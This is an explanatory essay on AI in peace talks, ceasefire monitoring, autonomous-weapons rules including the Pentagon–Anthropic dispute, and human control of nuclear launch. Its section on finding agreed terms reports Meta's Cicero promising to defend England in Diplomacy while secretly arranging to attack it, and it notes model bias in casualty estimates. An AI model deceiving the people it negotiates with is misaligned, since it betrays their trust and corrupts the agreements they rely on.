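An AI system could widen a war by accident, but ending one requires people who distrust each other to agree. AI is not publicly known to have settled any war. The best-documented use of AI in current peace talks is by one of the parties, Russia. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy in the talks with Ukraine, told a Moscow conference that AI helped him prepare for negotiations and write proposals that better reflected Russia's position. RBC-Ukraine's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* adds that he did not name the models. No similar use is publicly known in the talks on Gaza or Iran.

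Dmitriev was describing a tool for arguing one side's case. It may help Russia win better terms, but Ukraine can use one too, and stronger arguments on both sides do not bring their positions closer. A mediator would want AI to find terms both sides accept, draft and summarise documents, consult large populations, and monitor a ceasefire.

### Finding terms both sides accept

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, planned its own moves, and wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, its average score was more than twice that of the human players.

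Cicero was an early sign that a program could bargain in ordinary language, but it bargained to win. Although its designers had tried to make it honest, Park and colleagues (2024) described a game of Diplomacy in which it promised to defend England after arranging with Germany to attack England.

Google DeepMind built its Habermas Machine to find statements that people with different opinions can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

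1. Each person wrote an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the program counted these predictions like votes in an election.
4. The group ranked the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the program revised it.

In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator and wrote statements, as the program did. The other members preferred the program's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In the main experiments, the gap between the share of a group that supported a proposal and the share that opposed it grew by about eight percentage points. It did not grow when people only read each other's opinions.

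However, the human mediators were not professionals, and groups seemed to converge similarly when the human's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator consult everyone privately before proposing anything, rather than from the AI.

The views of a further 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, also moved closer together on several questions, but not on Brexit. Positions in a war are probably more like those on Brexit. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a government that signs a peace agreement may lose territory.

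The voting method does not suit peace talks between two governments either, because each can refuse a deal regardless of the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that could consider only the most dissatisfied participant. This is closer to how peace talks work, but it may reward whichever side exaggerates its objections.

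Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a more realistic dispute. They had 164 people play an online seller arguing over a basketball jersey with an angry buyer, played by GPT-4o. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some an untrained human mediator and some none.

| Mediator | Talks that failed | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
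| AI | 47% | 38% |
| Untrained person | 58% | 7% |
| None | 54% | – |

The AI mediator clearly calmed the sellers and suggested far more compromises, but the differences in how often talks failed could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 points more than with no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which governments at war try hard to hide.

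Language models still give weak advice on real conflicts. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), by the peacebuilding institute IFIT, tested six models on situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Their average score was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. ChatGPT scored highest with 47, just below the pass mark of 50. IFIT scored the advice against its own standards, so the results do not show whether following it would bring peace.

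### Hidden limits and broken promises

In the bargaining model described earlier, two states may fight because each hides what it would accept. In the original example, state A would accept any share above 0.5 and state B would concede up to 0.75. If both disclosed their limits in confidence to a program they trusted, it could report that a deal exists and propose the midpoint, 0.625.

But both sides have an incentive to lie, and more intelligent software does not remove it. If A claims to need 0.70 and B claims it can concede only 0.60, the program will wrongly report that no deal is possible.

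Honest answers carry a different risk, because the program's proposal can reveal one side's limit to the other. If A knows that the program always proposes the midpoint between the two limits, it can work out B's limit by doubling the proposal and subtracting its own limit: 2 × 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.75. A can do this without hacking the program, and will still know B's limit if the talks collapse. A program that reported only whether a deal is possible would reveal less.

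If both sides agree on A's chance of winning, the program does not need to know their limits. Giving A a share equal to that chance, 0.6 in the example, leaves both sides better off than fighting. Disagreement about who would win is harder to resolve. A program could examine secret evidence from both armies and give each the same estimate, but each army would prefer to show only the evidence that makes it look strong.

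Even a perfect estimate would not make promises believable. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that this is because rebels usually have to disarm under a settlement, after which the government can break its word. Outside troops can protect disarmed rebels, but a language model has no troops to send or aid to withhold.

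Games between models had similar results. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that 65% of games ended in conflict under the basic rules, compared with 42.5% when the models could send messages. In the conflicts that still occurred with messaging, more often only one side attacked, so communication encouraged restraint but sometimes left the restrained side exposed.

When the players knew that the game would end, every game led to conflict. Standard theory predicts this because nobody can punish an attack in the last round. Each player therefore expects one and has a reason to strike in the round before, and so on back to the start. A truce with a fixed end date could create the same problem, particularly if both governments were taking advice from models that rarely concede in simulations.

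### Drafting and summarising

Mediation teams are often small and have too much to read. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who named complicated sets of actors and fragmented information as the greatest pressures. A program that sorts documents and summarises the parties' positions would be useful. The paper recommends starting with a narrow pilot tool for simulating scenarios, under the mediator's control.

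Summaries for a mediator's own use need the least supervision, as long as each claim links to the original passage and someone checks the important ones. The main danger is an invented or distorted fact. In the wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia, a human gamemaster missed its misuse of a treaty. A party that found such an error in a mediator's proposal might suspect a trick.

Treaty language needs much closer supervision, because small differences in wording can matter for decades. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text says "des territoires occupés", which can mean all of the territories, and governments have argued about the difference ever since. Negotiators also sometimes choose a vague phrase because neither side would sign a clear one, so a program that made the text more precise could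 undo the agreement.

The language of a question can also bias a model's answer. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes. Its estimates were about 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Two delegations that consulted the same model in their own languages could therefore arrive at talks with different death tolls, each believing it had checked its figures.

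### Consulting large populations

Leaders can agree on terms that their public then rejects. In October 2016 Colombian voters narrowly turned down a peace agreement that their government had spent about four years negotiating with the FARC rebels, and the government had to renegotiate it. Asking many people for their views early might reveal such opposition before negotiators settle the terms.

The UN first used AI to consult the public during an active mediation in June 2020. *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, published by the UN envoy's office for Yemen (OSESGY), describes a two-day online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis. One person could put questions to the whole group, and software analysed the answers as they came in. Participants liked being anonymous, but Muna Luqman, who runs a Yemeni aid group, missed most of the open questions because the next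 one appeared too soon. The envoy, Martin Griffiths, acknowledged that such consultations reach a limited range of people.

In January 2021 the UN's acting envoy for Libya, Stephanie Williams, held a similar discussion with 1,000 people. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% wanted national elections on 24 December that year. The consultation had correctly identified a popular demand but gave nobody the power to enforce it. The elections did not take place, because Libya's politicians could not agree on the rules or on who could stand.

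The UN has since used this technology in more than 20 places, according to the Finnish peace organisation CMI (2026). CMI itself went further in Yemen between January and March 2025, when it consulted 150 young people in 17 of the country's 21 governorates without a human facilitator (Kufus, 2026, *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*). A WhatsApp chatbot asked them ten open questions, which they could answer by text or voice whenever they had a connection. Software then transcribed, translated and grouped the answers, and staff checked the output.

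The chatbot ran safely enough without supervision, but the interpretation of the answers needed human checks. In some answers the software confused federalism with decentralisation. The distinction matters in Yemen, where the national dialogue of 2013–2014 collapsed partly over federalism. The checks were important because CMI passed the findings to the political parties.

About 77% of the participants liked a proposed vision for the country's future. Parties that had helped write the vision also nominated the participants, so the figure is weak evidence of what young Yemenis in general think. The group's roughly even split on whether national reconciliation was still possible may be more useful to a mediator, who can consider it without treating it as a vote.

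### Why the parties would trust it

Warring parties confide in a mediator only if they have accepted that mediator and expect fair treatment and confidentiality. They also need someone to hold responsible if something goes wrong. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* therefore require informed consent, keep responsibility with people, and warn against treating a model's output as neutral.

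The supplier of a model can also affect whether the parties will use it. *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (Kristoffer Lidén, Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2026) raises the growing influence of technology companies. Russia would hardly enter its minimum terms into a model from an American company that also supplies the Pentagon, and Ukraine would be just as unwilling to use a Russian model. A mediator could reduce the risk of a leak by running an open model on computers with no outside connection, but the model could still be biased.

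One simple test for bias is to swap the names of the two countries in an otherwise identical dispute and see whether the proposed terms change. The informal test described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated American and Chinese civilians very differently, suggests this is worth doing. Both delegations should be able to run the test themselves. A human mediator should have to explain and defend every proposal, because no leader could defend the terms at home if the only explanation were that the program recommended them.

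### Monitoring a ceasefire

Good monitoring can make ceasefire promises easier to believe, which a clever proposal cannot do. *Enabling Peace* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, estimates that monitors in Ukraine might have to cover a front line of more than 1,000 kilometres, and argues that technology would reduce how many people are needed. Ukrinform's *Zelensky explaining how ceasefire can be monitored* reports that the Ukrainian president wants to use satellites, drones and joint intelligence with the United States.

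Software is well suited to the first stage of ceasefire monitoring. It can compare satellite pictures to find vehicles that have moved, or locate an explosion by comparing when several microphones recorded it. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second corresponds to about 34 metres. That is precise enough to find the crater, but finding it does not always establish who fired, especially if the weapon was a small drone.

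The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the earlier ceasefires in eastern Ukraine with patrols, cameras and drones, and recorded about 400,000 violations in 2017 alone. The fighting continued and the organization could not punish anyone, so a lack of observations was not the main problem. GCSP therefore wants monitoring to come with a way of holding violators accountable and, if possible, with verification (establishing whether a party has broken the terms).

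CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* proposes sanctions that would take effect automatically if Russia broke a ceasefire. An international body would run the sensors and investigate violations. Automatic sanctions are sensible if they follow the investigators' finding, since Russia could not then count on Western governments hesitating. Imposing them on the software's first alarm would be reckless. If the sensors recorded 5,000 suspicious events a day and the software wrongly attributed one in 1,000 to Russia, there would be five false accusations every day.

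A slower response plan leaves time to check an alarm. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and West agree on 72-hour military response plan* describes a first response within 24 hours, starting with a diplomatic warning. American forces would join within 72 hours, and only after a larger escalation. A day is usually long enough for an investigator to compare the alarm with other evidence and call the accused side.

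### Forces that hold fire by themselves

Governments could also program drones not to fire across a ceasefire line, or vehicles to pull back once sensors confirmed that enemy vehicles had done the same. No army is publicly known to have agreed to such an arrangement with an enemy, so the case for it is only theoretical.

Withdrawing weapons would reassure an opponent more than promising to hold fire. Satellites can show that armed vehicles have moved 20 kilometres back, and at 30 kilometres an hour they would need 40 minutes to return. Outsiders cannot see whether a drone's software is set to hold fire, and its owner can change the setting in seconds.

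Automatic withdrawal is also easier to exploit, because an enemy that learned the rule could fake the trigger signal and then occupy the empty ground or attack civilians the vehicles had been protecting. Commanders therefore need to be able to halt the vehicles where they are, which stops a mistaken retreat without starting a fight.

Any supervising officer should be able to stop the weapons from firing, but only a senior person who knows the political situation and has evidence from a second source should be able to lift the restriction. Units under attack would need an exception for defences that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Neither the mediator nor the enemy should be able to control an army's weapons, because no army would accept this and a hacker might take over the controls. But monitors should learn immediately when someone lifts the restriction, so they can ask why before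 the other side assumes an attack is coming.

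## National rules on human control over weapons

Armies do not let enemy inspectors see how they have programmed their weapons, so for now each government decides for itself how closely people must supervise its weapons. The United States has published probably the most detailed rules of any major military power, but they are looser than many people assume.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

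The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 edition used the same words. CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

This rule does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who studies an area and decides to launch a drone there has exercised that judgement, even if the drone then chooses its targets with nobody watching. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not ban any type of weapon either (Breaking Defense, 2023).

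Human Rights Watch (2023) regards the revision as a missed chance to clear up the first edition's ambiguities. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a drone that searches for targets for hours need different kinds of supervision. But the directive never sets a minimum level of human judgement, so an officer who thinks a weapon has too little supervision cannot point to a rule that it breaks.

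Most of the directive concerns design and testing. Among other things, the military has to make sure that:

- the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it
- it completes an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator
- trained operators can readily understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off
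- the relevant staff can audit its technology and data
- testers check it again after changes to the system.

Concern about long searches over wide areas kept LOCAAS out of service, and the requirement about time and area addresses that concern. But the requirement sets no maximum, and a commander may well intend a drone to spend 24 hours searching for targets.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research in the first review and the head of acquisition in the second. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets must go through both reviews again.

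Four groups of weapons skip this senior review, though they still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

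The exemption for weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels raises the most concern about escalation. The exemption for bases and crewed ships covers only attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers, but the one for drones and uncrewed vessels has no such limit. An uncrewed boat near a disputed coast could carry a gun that picks out approaching craft by itself, with a supervisor ashore, without the three officials ever having to consider it. The boat's users would still have to follow their rules of engagement, but someone who knows the political situation should have a say before such a weapon can fire the first shot between two patrols.

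The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, except for its legal part, when there is an urgent military need. The waiver makes sense for a weapon that troops need within weeks, but governments tend to treat many needs as urgent in a crisis.

The directive also does not apply to mines, cyber tools or any system that is not a weapon. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic points out that it binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover police, border forces or the CIA, which has been active in American drone operations abroad.

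### A revision with no public result

President Trump ordered a new version in a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

Congress may know more than the public does. A law passed in 2023 requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. A later law requires a yearly report through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

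These laws give Congress information but do not fix the directive's content, so a defense secretary can loosen it without a vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law or refuse to fund particular uses. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a step in this direction, but rules approved by a panel still need the agreement of both chambers and the president.

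Meanwhile, in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect AI and required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

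### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic insisted on keeping both, though it had already loosened its terms to let military users analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude.

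Anthropic's argument was mainly practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also thought that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

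Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 pm on 27 February, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the bans.

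The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But Anthropic's bans were only contract terms. The company couldn't enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used Claude, so the bans gave Anthropic no way to switch the model off during a battle.

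#### The blacklisting and two court rulings

When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and formally declared it a supply-chain risk in early March.

Anthropic went to court in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Its lawyer argued that a government can simply decline to buy a model it distrusts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

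The California court took much the same view on 27 August, holding that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but that the wider measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It found no good evidence that the company would sabotage its model. Hegseth's threat also counted against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company endangered it.

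On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It did not require a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

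For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California decision against the wider measures is still in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

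#### What other companies accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. OpenAI published part of a further agreement just after the blacklisting. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

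OpenAI's clause sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, but its protection depends on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "judgment", which an officer can exercise before launch. If the revised directive required less, the clause would probably protect less too.

Neither company's terms would have done much to prevent the errors in Iran. Anthropic's ban covered autonomous warfare but not advice, so Claude's work in Maven apparently broke no condition. That use already affected who died, yet it was almost unregulated. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were fighting mostly over a future use.

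### What other governments say they would allow

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its position sounds stricter than the American one, but it would probably still allow a British officer to launch the same drone on the same mission.

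China says it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it gave them five basic characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

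Most readers take this to mean that the ban covers only weapons that have all five, which would make it very narrow. A drone that searches a city and attacks people it classifies as soldiers would escape the ban if it had a recall command, or if its software stopped learning before launch, as it does in most current systems. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that killed regardless of the target would be illegal even without the ban.

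The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. This is stricter than anything in the American directive, since a drone that has lost its radio link would not qualify. But many weapons fit neither the paper's definition of acceptable nor its definition of unacceptable. One example is a missile that attacks only radars and that nobody can recall. China has not explained how such a missile should be treated.

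Russia agrees that people should keep control of weapons but holds that each state should choose the form of that control. It has mentioned options such as limits on a mission's targets, area and duration, or a way for an operator to step in. These measures are sensible and resemble those that Work and Horowitz favour. But a state that chooses its own form of control can always say that it has complied, so a rival could not use Russia's promise to predict how a Russian drone will behave near the rival's border.

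Israel has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In the UN talks, it has said that human judgement will always be part of the process, and that people can exercise it during design, testing and planning as well as during an attack. On that view, the officers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name were only one of several human checks. The approach works if the earlier checks were good, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were, because the military publishes no details.

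Ukraine does not appear to have a detailed public rule either. Its officials usually say that a person makes the decision to attack. But in 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital policy minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine has much less reason than Britain to give up such weapons, because it is fighting for survival against an army that jams its drones every day.

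### How the rules measure up to the five conditions

Directive 3000.09 is the easiest of these policies to test against the five conditions of supervision, because it is the most specific.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Clear feedback on the system's status | What else is in the target area, and how a rival would interpret the attack |
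| Time | The attack ends within the intended period | How long a person has to judge a target |
| Competence | Training and controls that trained operators understand | Whether operators can recognise the software's mistakes |
| Authority | Users act with care and follow the law and their orders | Whether a junior operator may overrule the system |
| A way to stop it | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether the command can reach a weapon that has lost its link |

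The directive is strongest on competence and on ways to stop a weapon, which engineers can build and test, and weakest on time. A designer could meet every requirement in the table's middle column and still give the operator half a second, as with C-RAM.

Of the five conditions, China's description of acceptable weapons clearly covers only the ability to stop them. The British policy could cover all five or very few, depending on what officials consider appropriate in a given context. Russia's position doesn't guarantee any specific condition.

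### Software that only recommends

Nearly all of these positions concern weapons, and the American directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The directive would require two rounds of approval by senior officials for a new missile that selected its own targets, but none for a program that proposed 1,000 targets a day for ordinary missiles, even though the program could affect far more people.

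Other rules partly address human control over weapons. The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, whatever software they use. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for systems that staff understand and can audit and switch off. Britain went further in 2024 with internal rules that cover AI throughout its armed forces, including programs that only give advice.

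General principles are easy to satisfy on paper. None of the American rules sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or requires reviewers to check it against a second source. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab.

The European Union's AI Act sets out detailed duties of this kind for civilian systems. Once the duties apply, the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. These duties cover four of the five conditions fairly well. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that an army uses to pick bombing targets, because defence policy belongs mainly to the member states.

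The exemption has a fair legal basis, and rules written for job applications would work badly on a battlefield. But few European governments have adopted equally specific rules for military use.

### Whether strict rules lose battles

Many officers fear that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. If a person must approve each attack at the last moment, at most 40 drones can strike. If software may take over, the other 60 can also look for targets. Automatic targeting in Ukraine finds less than half of its targets, according to the drone developer Matviyuk. At that rate, the software would add fewer than 30 attacks, which is still a big gain for an army that is short of drones.

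This argument is strong against a rule that always requires a human in the loop, but much weaker against Directive 3000.09, which contains no such rule. The directive's senior review takes place before a weapon is fielded, so it cannot slow troops down in a firefight. The review does delay new weapons, but it can be waived in urgent cases, and defences against massed missile attacks are exempt.

Skipping the tests can also lose battles. Patriot batteries reacted quickly in 2003, but they killed three allied airmen. A drone that often mistakes its own side's vehicles for the enemy's will soon lose the trust of the soldiers who have to advance beneath it.

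The argument is also weak for targets that planners know about in advance, because a longer review of those in Iran would mostly have required more staff.

The benefit of autonomy also depends on where the weapon is used. At an active front, almost every vehicle on the far side of the line belongs to the enemy, and a mistaken attack cannot start a war because one is already under way. Off a disputed coast in peacetime, there may be nothing a drone should attack, and a mistake could start a war, which would be far worse than losing the drone. A government could therefore reasonably allow autonomous attacks at the front and forbid them off the coast. None of the governments discussed here appears to have published such a distinction, though their secret rules of engagement may contain one.

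## Commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

None of the national rules on conventional weapons guarantees that a person will judge each attack, but several governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. How much protection this promise offers depends on what machines have already done by the time a leader has to decide.

### Where AI can enter

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of an attack and carry nuclear orders. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, count as AI only software trained on large datasets, which leaves out programs that follow rules written by engineers. A military could use trained software for five jobs:

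- Warning: it classifies satellite and radar readings. A mistake could invent an attack or hide a real one.
- Intelligence: it looks for signs that a rival is preparing to strike, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases. A mistake could make an exercise look like the start of a war.
- Planning: it matches weapons to targets and drafts the options a leader will see. It might leave out the mildest one.
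- Communications: it routes messages around damaged links and searches for intruders. A fault could hold up an order, including an order to stop.
- Launch: it sends the order to fire by itself.

No government is publicly known to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Other uses of AI in nuclear forces are much closer to adoption. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission. The remark was about analysing large streams of data, so it does not show that AI judges whether an attack is under way.

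### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet system Perimeter came closer to automatic launch than any other system the public knows about. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in it for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a procedure that went roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and other equipment checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked.
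3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly over the country and send launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

The Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty. Outsiders do not know how much Russia has changed it since then, or whether the officers still have the same role.

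Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, saw it as a safety measure because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow can ignore a doubtful alarm. This is a good argument, and it holds even if the enemy does not know the system exists. Its main weakness is that the officers in the bunker would have no leader to ask and little evidence beyond the system's own signals, so they would be poorly placed to recognise a fault.

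In August 2019, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US counterpart to the Soviet Union's semi-automatic nuclear launch system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested that an AI system could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions the president had made in advance.

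Their system would have been more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, but theirs was meant to save minutes, so it would apparently have had to act on a warning, which might be false.

The proposal found little official support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted much more AI in the armed forces, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The United States also needs such a system less than most countries do, because its submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate hours or days later. The system might also add little deterrence, since British politicians in the survey experiment were only slightly less willing to defy an automated threat.

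An attack might well destroy North Korea's leadership. A law the country adopted in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This probably means that officers would carry out orders prepared in advance, but the text does not rule out a launch by a machine.

### What governments have promised

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. They made the promise in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters most because it extends the promise to warnings and intelligence. The three countries did not specify in the paper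 which actions are critical.

The understanding between the United States and China is narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. It was the first time China had agreed to such a statement with the United States.

American law is a little more specific about how a decision becomes a launch. The defence act of December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". A tougher bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, would have banned federal spending on an autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control,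 but it never became law.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach warnings and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if they count as critical |
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, 2024 | The human actions that carry out the president's decision | Only through a general duty to protect safeguards |
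| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, but it binds nobody |

Russia does not appear to have made a similar promise about AI, although the nuclear doctrine it published in November 2024 says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima understanding also does not specify when a person has to decide. A president who approved the system Lowther and McGiffin wanted could claim to have made the decision years earlier, when choosing its responses. That claim would be much harder to defend under the 2022 paper, which also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision.

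### A human decision on a machine's evidence

A program could wrongly classify satellite readings as a missile launch. A second program could then use this result to interpret movements at the rival's bases, and a language model could combine both into a briefing with three options. The president would hear of an attack from the warning centre, the intelligence staff and the briefing, although all three reports would rest on the same error. If the president then ordered a launch, the government would still have kept the promise made in Lima, because a person made the decision.

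Treating repeated reports as independent could greatly overstate the chance of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack that night are 1 to 100,000 before any reports arrive, and that each report is 100 times as likely to arrive if there is an attack as if there is not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, which makes them 10 to 1, a 91% chance of an attack. But if all three reports merely repeat the first program's result, they should count as one report, and the odds are then 1 to 1,000, a chance of about 0.1%.

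The president can tell these two situations apart only if someone knows where each report came from and at least one report is based on evidence that the first program has not processed. None of the commitments in the table explicitly requires this.

A promise about launch decisions also does not cover the steps that come before them. In June 1980 a duty officer sent American bomber crews to their aircraft because of a faulty chip, even though nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon. If an AI warning led one country to move its mobile missiles out of their bases, its rival might see this as preparation for an attack and move its own.

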